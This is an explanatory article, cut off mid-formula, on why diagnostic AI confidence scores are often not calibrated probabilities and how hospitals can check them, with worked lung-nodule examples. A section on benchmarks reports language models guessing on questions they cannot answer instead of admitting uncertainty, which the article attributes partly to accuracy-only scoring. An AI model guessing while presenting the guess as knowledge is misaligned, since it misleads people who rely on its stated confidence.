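# Confidence scores in diagnostic AI: why they are not calibrated probabilities, and how to check them

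## What "67% confidence" can mean

Diagnostic AI systems take in a scan, laboratory results or a written description of a patient and return a possible diagnosis. Many also return a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how reliable the diagnosis is. The score usually looks like a probability, and a doctor may well use it as one. That is sound only if the score is calibrated, which means that about 67 of every 100 patients who receive a score of 67% have the disease. For most products, nobody outside the company knows whether the score is calibrated.

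A CT scan of a 62-year-old former smoker might show a solid 12-millimetre nodule in her right lung, which the software reports as "malignant, 67% confidence". Her doctor can monitor the nodule with further scans, biopsy it, or refer her to a surgeon. To use the figure in making that choice, the doctor needs to know where it came from, and there are at least five possibilities.

### Five origins of the same figure

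The software may be a classifier, a model trained on many scans labeled with the correct diagnosis. A classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis on its list and picks the diagnosis with the highest number. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, defines confidence as the probability of the chosen label. In our patient's case, the classifier gave "malignant" 0.67 and "benign" 0.33.

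Commercial products often process a classifier's output before displaying it. In *Caveats in Using Abnormality/Probability Scores from Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Park and Hwang (2024) describe the usual sequence. The algorithm computes a number that resembles a probability and applies a preset cut-off to turn it into "present" or "absent". The product then displays either the raw number or a version converted to a more convenient scale. Park and Hwang call the displayed figure an abnormality score and warn radiologists not to read a score of 77% as a 77% probability of disease or 77% certainty in the diagnosis.

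Transpara, a product for reading mammograms, shows how far a score can be from a probability. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a score from 1 to 98, which the vendor divides into three bands. A score of 67 falls in the middle band, 43 to 74, where the vendor expects about 4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or 0.4%. From 75 upwards, it expects 167 per 1,000. The product also has a scale from 1 to 10, which *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (2025) describes as "calibrated" so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. Calibration in this sense determines how an examination ranks among others, not how often cancer is present at each score.

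Other vendors use other methods, which they often keep secret. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is a score enough?* that a software update can change what a score means, so that an image that used to get a 3 now gets a 2. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (2022) uses both "abnormality score" and "probability" for the output of one chest X-ray product.

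The remaining three possibilities arise when the software is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, obtained figures from such models in two ways. One was the token probability. They described a hospital patient in words, asked whether the patient had a particular diagnosis, and offered the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". They then took the model's raw internal scores for the two options and rescaled them to add up to 1. A 0.67 for "Yes" is strictly a probability about the next token. As Gao and colleagues note, nobody designed these models to output probabilities of medical outcomes.

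The stated confidence came from asking the model how likely the diagnosis was and having it write a percentage. The model generated the 67 as text, like the words around it, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it came from a calculation.

Finally, 67% can be the share of repeated runs on the same case that gave the most common diagnosis. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the diagnosis can change from run to run. The figure could come from two runs out of three or 67 out of 100. It measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake on every run scores 100%.

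A hospital's access to the model determines which of these figures it can obtain. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, sorted 27 methods into the same three families. Sixteen, including all those based on token probabilities, need the model's internal numbers, while the other eleven need only its written answers. A hospital using a model through a vendor's chat window can ask for a stated confidence or compare the answers from repeated runs, but it generally can't see the token probabilities.

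### The chance of the disease and the chance that the answer is right

Even with the origin settled, the figure can refer to two different things. Suppose the software gives our patient's doctor a full differential diagnosis, that is, a list of the conditions that could explain the nodule:

| Possible explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 67% |
| Scar from an old infection | 17% |
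| Benign tumour | 10% |
| Anything else | 6% |

Each row holds a disease probability, the chance that the patient has that named condition. The top row is also the answer confidence, the chance that the model's chosen answer is correct. The two are the same number here only because the chosen answer is the disease the doctor is worried about. If the report had read "benign, 67% confidence", the answer confidence would still be 67%, but the probability of cancer would be 33%, which is high enough to call for more tests. When there are only two options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a "benign" result can come with a cancer risk of up to 50%.

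Both meanings are in use. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* (2025) describes a confidence score as the model's estimate of the likelihood that its prediction is correct, which is answer confidence. Bernstein and colleagues discuss radiology scores that often represent the likelihood of a disease.

The other diagnoses also don't always share the remaining 33%. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) studied a chest X-ray product that gives a separate "confidence score" from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, including fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung and a fracture. A patient can have several of these at once, so a 67 for fluid implies nothing about the other seven, and the eight scores need not add up to 100.

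The distinction matters most when someone claims that a model is calibrated. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) imagine a patient who is told that she most likely has disease D, with probability 0.6, and that the model's answer confidence is calibrated, as the term is commonly used. She can conclude only that, among all patients given a 0.6 for any disease, 60% had the disease the model named. They then construct a case where this doesn't help her. The model tells half the patients "disease 1" and the other half "disease 2", always with a confidence of 0.6. The named disease is present in 20% of the first group and all of the second. The average is 60%, so the answer confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 0.6 is 40 percentage points off for both groups. Gupta and Ramdas propose checking calibration separately for each named disease.

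Calibration can thus refer to a weaker or a stronger claim. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, treats checking only the largest probability as an easier standard than checking each diagnosis against all the rest. The harder standard is the relevant one for a doctor deciding about cancer.

Confidence intervals are easy to mistake for confidence scores. If a study finds that a program detects 80% of cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 85%, the interval shows how precisely a study of that size could measure the detection rate. The 95% does not apply to any one patient. Damar and Yaman's article reports both the product's confidence scores and confidence intervals around its own results. An interval can also surround one patient's probability, and Park and Hwang insist on distinguishing that interval from the probability itself. A model might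 put the chance of disease at 90% while having too little information about such cases for anyone to rely on that figure.

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. It is a single figure for the whole test, however clear or unclear each scan is, so a model with 90% accuracy can properly report 67% confidence in a hard case. Accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate.

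### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a claim about a group. Our patient either has cancer or doesn't, so her result alone can't show whether 67% was right. Gupta and Ramdas illustrate this with weather forecasts. We can collect all the days with a forecast of 0.7 and check whether it rained on about seven in ten, but we can't find out whether the "true" chance of rain last Tuesday was 0.7. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, similarly write that of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 should have the disease or go on to develop it. The actual count will vary by chance. With 100 patients at a perfectly calibrated 67%, the number who have the disease will usually be between 58 and 76.

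Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which patients with the disease get higher scores than patients without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks patients no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

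An invented example shows the difference between calibration and discrimination, which AUROC measures. A model gives 100 patients a score of 67%, and 67 of them have cancer. It gives another 100 patients a score of 10%, and 10 of them have cancer. The model is calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.80. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but the model would no longer be calibrated. Patients with a score of 33.5% would have cancer 67% of the time.

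| Group | Patients with cancer | Original score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 higher-risk patients | 67 | 67% | 33.5% |
| 100 lower-risk patients | 10 | 10% | 5% |

Every patient who scored above another still does, so the AUROC is still exactly 0.80. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because cancer is now twice as common in each group as the score implies. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a more drastic change. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear not to need a major operation.

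A model can also be calibrated but useless for telling which patients have cancer. A model that gave all 200 patients in the example a score of 38.5% would be calibrated, since 77 of the 200 have cancer, but every patient would have the same score.

### Prevalence, the reference standard and the decision threshold

That 38.5% is the prevalence, the share of patients in a given group who have the disease. It is below 1% among women who come for routine mammograms, but may be a third or more among patients whom other doctors have referred to a cancer clinic. For an individual patient, doctors use a related measure, the pretest probability, which is the chance of disease before the test result is known. Park and Hwang stress that the same abnormality score implies a higher chance of disease in a patient whose pretest probability was higher, so a given score does not correspond to the same probability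 everywhere.

The number of patients counted as having a disease also depends on the reference standard, the method used to establish who has it. For a lung nodule, this might be a pathologist's examination of the tissue or a year of scans to see whether the nodule grows. Damar and Yaman used the radiologist's signed CT report as the reference standard for each chest X-ray, and they counted a finding as present even if the report called it only "possible" or "suspicious". This is defensible because doctors often act on such wording. A stricter rule would have counted fewer patients as having the finding, so the same scores would have looked higher relative to the measured rate.

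The decision threshold is the probability above which a doctor would act. Van Calster and colleagues argue in their 2024 guidance that the threshold must be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of missing a disease against the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. With ADNEX, doctors often use 10% as the threshold for the more extensive operation, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries agreed that thresholds from 5% to 40% were plausible. A 5% threshold means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two.

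A vendor's cut-off also divides patients into positive and negative, but it is a point on the vendor's own scale. The product in Damar and Yaman's hospital calls a finding positive above 50, while the one in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* does so above 15%. For software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, the World Health Organization advises against using one cut-off score in all settings because the products perform differently in different populations, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024).

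*Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a common scheme for managing lung nodules. Patients with a cancer risk below 5% have follow-up scans, those between 5% and 65% have further tests, and those above 65% go straight to surgery. The paper adds that guidelines differ on these thresholds. If our patient's 67% is a calibrated probability of disease, she would go straight to surgery under this scheme, but would have a biopsy first if the upper threshold were 70%.

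One doctor might order a biopsy when the probability of cancer reaches 10%, while another operates without a biopsy at 70%. If 67% of patients with her score have cancer, only the first doctor should act. If the true share is 85%, both should act, and if it is 6%, neither should. Her place in the ranking could be the same in all three cases. A ranking is enough for a radiologist deciding which scan to open first, but these two doctors have to compare a probability with a threshold. With the halved scores from the example above, the first doctor would see 5% for everyone in the lower-risk group and send all 100 patients home, including the ten with cancer.

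## Why a model's output need not match the frequency of disease

### From raw scores to numbers that add up to 1

When a classifier reads our patient's scan, it first computes a raw score, or logit, for each diagnosis. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the software computes 1.2 for "malignant" and 0.5 for "benign". Neural networks typically turn logits into confidence scores with a formula called softmax, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

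probability of a diagnosis = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all diagnoses

If the logits are 1.2 for "malignant" and 0.5 for "benign", softmax calculates e^1.2 (3.32) and e^0.5 (1.65), then divides each by their sum, 4.97. This gives scores of 0.67 for "malignant" and 0.33 for "benign". Models with only two possible answers often compute a single logit and apply the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit)). This gives the same score for "malignant" as softmax if the single logit equals the "malignant" logit minus the "benign" logit.

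The division in softmax makes the scores add up to 1 whatever the logits are. If both logits had been twice as large, 2.4 and 1.0, the software would have reported 0.80 and 0.20, which also add up to 1. Doubling every patient's logits would leave the patients ranked in the same order. At most one of the two sets of scores can match how often such patients have cancer, and whether either does depends on how the developers trained the model, not on softmax.

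### Why training can produce true probabilities

There is a good argument that training should make a model's output match the frequency of disease. Most classifiers learn by minimising the log loss, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The penalty is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.40 when it is 0.67, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

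Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 training scans, 67 of which show cancer. It has to give all 100 the same probability of cancer. If it gives 0.5, its average penalty (log loss) is 0.69. At 0.9, the average rises to 0.83 because each of the 33 benign scans receives a large penalty. The average is lowest, at 0.63, when the model gives 0.67. More generally, the expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which Guo and colleagues cite as a standard result.

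A model can therefore be calibrated without anyone aiming for it, but it needs to be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and to have plenty of correctly labeled training data from the population where doctors will use it. For example, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths inside it. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained it on 2,695 women and tested it on 674 others from the same study. Its calibration intercept, which is 0 when probabilities are neither too high nor too low overall, was 0.06.

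A classifier's output can be a probability under certain conditions, but those conditions often fail, and each failure distorts the score differently.

### Overfitting

The argument for log loss holds only if the model treats similar scans alike. A large neural network can instead memorise its training scans one by one. Each memorised scan has a single known outcome, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives that outcome a probability of 1. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. It does so by making its logits larger, as in the step from 0.67 to 0.80 above. The logits are still large for new patients, but the model is right less often.

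Guo and colleagues experimented mostly on everyday photographs and text rather than medical images. They compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps whichever version makes the fewest errors would thus choose the one with the worse probabilities. Deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated, as were networks trained with little weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's internal weights small), though the researchers say they can't claim that these features were the cause.

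This result describes the networks of 2017, though it is still widely cited as showing that modern neural networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters on which earlier designs relied. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, and the paper concluded that the network's design matters a great deal. A hospital can therefore infer little about a product's calibration from the fact that it contains a large neural network.

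Small datasets cause overfitting in simpler models too. Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2019 against trying out too many patient characteristics on too few patients. They wrote that the predicted risks usually come out too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The second error is easier to overlook because a patient with a score of 2% is unlikely to be sent for a biopsy.

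### Prevalence

A model with perfect calibration in its training population can still lose it in a clinic where the disease is rarer. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 67% means odds of 0.67 ÷ 0.33, or 2.03. For a scan with a given appearance, Bayes' rule is:

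odds of disease = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often scans like this one occur among patients with the disease and among patients without it. The equation holds both in the training population and in the new clinic. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both places, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ training prevalence odds)

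Suppose half the patients in the training data had cancer, so the training prevalence odds are 1. In a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer, the prevalence odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.0526. Our patient's odds fall from 2.03 to 2.03 × 0.0526, or about 0.107, which is a probability of about 9.7%.

Suppose 6.1% of people with cancer get a score of about 67%, and so do 3.0% of people without it. In a group with equal numbers of each, 67% of the people who get this score have cancer. In a clinic with 20,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have cancer, 61 patients with cancer and 570 without it get the score. Cancer is therefore present in 61 of the 631 patients with that score, or 9.7%.

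| Prevalence in the clinic | Chance of cancer at a score of 67% (model trained at 50% prevalence) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |

A doctor whose threshold for ordering a biopsy is 10% would order one for our patient based on the displayed figure, but not based on 9.7%.

The formula assumes that the score was calibrated in the training population. If overfitting had already inflated a true 55% to 67%, the formula would start from the wrong odds. It also assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, and that patients without it do too. This second assumption often fails. A cancer clinic sees larger and more advanced tumours than a screening programme does, and its patients without cancer are also different, because another doctor found something suspicious enough to refer them.

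The formula can also correct for the same thing twice. Suppose cancer is more common in one clinic only because its patients are older, and the model already accounts for age correctly. Its scores will then be higher in that clinic without any adjustment, and applying the formula would make them too high. Van Calster and colleagues note that the characteristics in a model usually explain some but not all of the difference between hospitals, so the right correction may lie between none and the full formula.

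The formula can sometimes get even the direction of the error wrong. One example is a model for coronary artery disease. Its developers used data in which 31% of patients had the disease, and other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Because prevalence was higher in Innsbruck, the formula implies that the model's risks should have been too low there, but they were too high. A hospital can use the formula to see how far off a score might be, but it still has to compare the corrected scores with its own patients' diagnoses.

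### Rebalanced training data

Developers often balance the training data so that half the patients have the disease, because otherwise the model might achieve high accuracy by calling everyone healthy. They may discard healthy patients at random (undersampling) or duplicate patients with the disease (oversampling). Another method, SMOTE, creates synthetic patients with the disease, whose measurements lie between those of two real ones. Developers can also give each patient with the disease more weight in the log loss. A weight of 19 has the same effect on the loss as 19 copies of the patient.

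All of these methods teach the model a prevalence that its future patients don't have. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' training data, 19.2% of the women had a malignant tumour. According to the prevalence formula, balancing the groups should shift the calibration intercept to −1.44 log odds, and a negative intercept means that the probabilities are too high. The measured intercepts for the rebalanced models ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. At −1.44, a woman with a score of 67% has about a 33% chance of a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, so a study that reported only discrimination would have missed the problem.

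Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using eight types of model. Here are the calibration intercepts for four of their models, next to the value that the prevalence formula gives for balanced training data:

| Outcome and type of model | Patients with the outcome | Not rebalanced | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
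|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −0.09 | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted decision trees | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted decision trees | 4.6% | −0.05 | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

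For logistic regression, the formula is almost exact. For boosted decision trees, which combine many small yes-or-no rules, it works for undersampling but can be far off for the two methods that duplicate or invent patients. This is probably because such flexible models can learn the added patients separately, which has less effect on the scores of new patients. Some other results don't fit the formula. For a model of low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, it gives an intercept of −2.24, but undersampling produced −1.02. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 without any rebalancing, so leaving the data alone doesn't guarantee good calibration either.

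*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports that the formula corrects undersampled models but not those trained with SMOTE. SMOTE's synthetic patients change what the disease looks like in the data as well as how common it is, which violates the formula's second assumption. Undersampling, however, discards information. In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, where one group was 70 times as large as the other, undersampling raised the average gap between reported and observed frequencies from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points, largely because too few examples remained to learn from.

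Researchers disagree about whether rebalancing has benefits that make up for this. Liu found that SMOTE did little harm to calibration and usually improved discrimination enough to be worthwhile. Andersen and colleagues found no such gain. In their study, SMOTE lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and the other two methods changed it even less. Their study covers more datasets, all of them clinical, so it is the better guide for a hospital. It also agrees with the simulations in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024), which tested four rebalancing methods with six kinds of model in 18 scenarios. The models trained on unaltered data were calibrated as well as the rebalanced ones or better in every scenario, and adjusting the rebalanced models' scores afterwards did not always undo the harm.

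Lowering the cut-off is a simpler way than rebalancing to keep a model from calling everyone healthy. With a cut-off of 50%, van den Goorbergh and colleagues' unaltered model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours. With a cut-off of 19.2%, it detected roughly 70%, about as many as with rebalancing and with a similar number of false alarms, and its probabilities stayed accurate.

Published studies seldom reveal the problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, examined 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration. A hospital considering a product should therefore ask the vendor whether the developers rebalanced or weighted the training data, and whether they corrected the scores afterwards.

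### Labels and measurements

Log loss pushes a model's output toward the frequency of the label in its training data, which may differ from the frequency of the disease. Suppose the developers of the lung software had no biopsy results and took their labels from radiologists' reports. Of 100 scans like our patient's, 67 show cancer. If the radiologists report 80% of these cancers and wrongly report cancer in 5% of the other scans, about 55 of the 100 scans will have the label "cancer". A perfectly trained model would output 55%, and it would appear perfectly calibrated when tested against more reports of the same kind. The developers could discover that 55% is too low only by testing the model against a better reference standard, such as biopsy results.

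Label errors can also make scores too high. Damar and Yaman counted a finding as present even when the CT report listed it only as "possible". A model trained on labels like these would estimate the chance that a radiologist mentions the finding, which is higher than the chance that the patient has it. Label errors are also rarely spread evenly across patients. If radiologists miss mostly small tumours, the scores will be too low mostly for patients with small tumours, and no single correction will work for everyone.

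Requiring better labels can narrow the range of patients in a study. The ovarian tumour study included only women who had surgery, because pathologists could then examine the tissue. Its probabilities may therefore not hold for women whose doctors decided to wait rather than operate.

Measurements also vary between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues give two examples: laboratory kits that return different values for the same substance, and ultrasound operators who disagree about how much blood flows through a tumour. If one hospital's measurements are consistently higher than those in the training data, the model's scores there will be consistently off. Suppose each additional millimetre of nodule diameter adds 0.15 to the model's logit, and our patient's hospital uses software that measures nodules 3 millimetres too large. This error raises her logit by 0.45 and her score from 67% to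 76%, past the 70% at which one of her doctors would operate.

### Token probabilities describe text

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model is also trained with log loss, but it learns to predict each token in an enormous collection of documents from the tokens before it. The best it can do is match how often each token comes next in documents of that kind. For our patient, this means how often a text that begins like her description goes on to say "cancer".

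A disease can be much more common in writing than in any clinic, because doctors publish case reports mostly about unusual patients and exam questions describe textbook cases. The prevalence formula doesn't help, because nobody knows how common each disease is in the training text, and a case written up for an exam doesn't read like an ordinary hospital record. In Gao and colleagues' tests of two models, the probabilities derived from tokens always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and 11% had heart failure.

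Token probabilities also depend on wording. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but the model splits the probability between the two phrases, so a less likely disease with only one name could rank higher. Researchers can avoid this by offering lettered options, but then the format affects the output, even though it has no bearing on the patient's risk. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which reordering the options produced double-digit differences in test performance, and changing how they were numbered had a similar effect.

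The probability a model assigns to its answer can differ from the patient's risk, as an example from Mondal and colleagues shows. They gave the model Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers on surgical wards and elsewhere, along with the share who work on surgical wards. They then asked for the probability that Sam, a hospital worker, had anxiety. The correct answer is about 11%, and the model chose the option "11%" with a token probability of 99.96%. A hospital that used the token probability as the confidence score would record 99.96% for a patient whose risk is about 11%.

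When the researchers had the same model respond in ordinary conversation, it first named anxiety as the most likely condition. It then correctly calculated probabilities of 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety, which contradicted its first answer. Across a range of such problems, many as simple as rolling dice, models did well on multiple-choice questions about probability, but the probabilities they assigned to possible continuations of a text were often far from the true ones.

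### What post-training changes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretrained language models can be well calibrated in one respect. If a model produces texts that it rates above a certain probability more often than they occur in the training data, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the log loss, so training isn't finished. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with the two frequencies about equal. Kalai and colleagues note that this is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single cut-off. But they also reproduce charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. The probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A to D on multiple-choice questions matched how often those options were correct after pretraining, but the match was much worse after further training.

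That further training, called post-training, turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Suppose that answer A is correct in 67% of cases that look alike to the model, answer B is correct in the rest, and a correct answer earns one point. A model that chooses A with probability 0.67 earns an average of 0.56 points, while one that always chooses A earns 0.67. The best probability for A is therefore 1, whereas under log loss it was 0.67. Training may stop well before the probability reaches 1, but it moves it in that direction, which partly determines the token probabilities measured afterwards.

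Research on language models can use "calibration" to mean that a model's output has the same statistics as its training text, which may confuse a medical reader. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a pretrained model that predicts well will inevitably produce some plausible falsehoods, and that post-training reduces them but makes the model less calibrated. For example, if the training data mention a person's birthday only once or not at all, the model can't work it out from a pattern. But sentences of the form "she was born on" continue with a date, so a model that imitates the text faithfully will supply one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, concludes that a model which has learned not to make things up "should be poorly calibrated"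 in this sense. Such a model can still give a doctor accurate probabilities, and one that says "I don't know" when it doesn't know is more useful to her than one that faithfully imitates its training text.

Comparing repeated runs does not require token probabilities, but every run can give the same wrong diagnosis if the question is misleading or leaves out a crucial piece of evidence, as Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*.

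### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests on which developers compete. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model scores best by always guessing. Their 2025 paper examined ten widely used tests, nine of which graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

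Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, measured as the share of all questions answered correctly.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75%, and nine at 90%. The arithmetic is the same as for a doctor's decision threshold.

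The *Nature* article tested this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and kept its answer only if the two agreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high score would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

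The negative scores are good evidence that these models answered too readily, at least on obscure factual questions. The experiment doesn't show that accuracy scoring caused this, because nobody trained the same model under both scoring systems and compared the results. The argument about incentives convincingly explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not the confidence score it attaches to the answer. A model could guess at every diagnosis and still accurately report that each guess has a 30% chance of being correct. Tests that count only correct answers give developers no reason to train a model to report accurate confidence scores, since those scores don't affect the test result.

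## How calibration is measured

Checking whether a score is calibrated means collecting the scores of many patients, waiting for their diagnoses and comparing the two. There are several ways to compare them, and a model can pass one and fail another. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) arranges these in four levels, each stricter than the one before.

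| Level | What has to match | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score and the prevalence | O:E ratio, calibration intercept |
| Weak | The average, and also the spread of the scores | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Each score and the frequency of disease among patients who receive it | Calibration plot, ECE, ICI |
| Strong | The score and the frequency of disease for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses | Practically impossible |

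Calibration in the usual sense is the moderate level.

### An example to work by hand

In this invented example, a hospital runs the lung software on 1,000 patients with known final diagnoses and sorts them by score into five groups of 200.

| Mean score | Expected cancers | Observed cancers | Observed frequency | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 2% | 3 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 10% | 10 |
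| 40% | 80 | 44 | 22% | 18 |
| 67% | 134 | 80 | 40% | 27 |
| 90% | 180 | 140 | 70% | 20 |
| **All: 44.4%** | **444** | **288** | **28.8%** | |

Our patient's score is 67%, but the observed frequency in her group, the fourth, is 40%. Under the scheme for lung nodules described earlier, she would go straight to surgery if her doctors relied on the displayed score, but would have further tests if they used the observed frequency. The software still ranks patients well, with an AUROC of 0.82. This AUROC and the calculations below use each group's mean score for every patient in it.

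### Mean calibration

The simplest check compares two totals:

O:E ratio = number of patients with the disease ÷ sum of all patients' scores

The sum of the scores is the number of cases the model predicts. For example, 200 patients with a score of 5% contribute 10 predicted cases. In the lung example, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 288 ÷ 444, or 0.65. A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high overall, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low.

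Overestimating risk can nearly double the number of people selected for treatment. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues described a comparison of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

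The calibration intercept measures the same error on the scale of log odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is a probability. The analyst fits a logistic model with a single unknown number, a:

log odds of disease = a + log odds of the score

The best value of a makes the adjusted scores add up to the observed number of cases. In the example, a is about −1.08, which multiplies every patient's odds by e^(−1.08), or 0.34. Our patient's odds fall from 2.03 to 0.69, a probability of 41%. The intercept is harder to interpret than the O:E ratio, but it shows directly how far to shift the scores.

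Mean calibration is a low standard. A program that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 28.8% would meet it perfectly.

### Weak calibration

Shifting the scores by −1.08 leaves a pattern in the errors. The top group now has an adjusted score of 75%, though only 70% of its patients have cancer, and the second group has 8%, though 10% do. The adjusted scores are too high at the top and too low near the bottom, so they are too spread out. The calibration slope, b, measures this. It comes from the same logistic model with a second unknown:

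log odds of disease = a + b × log odds of the score

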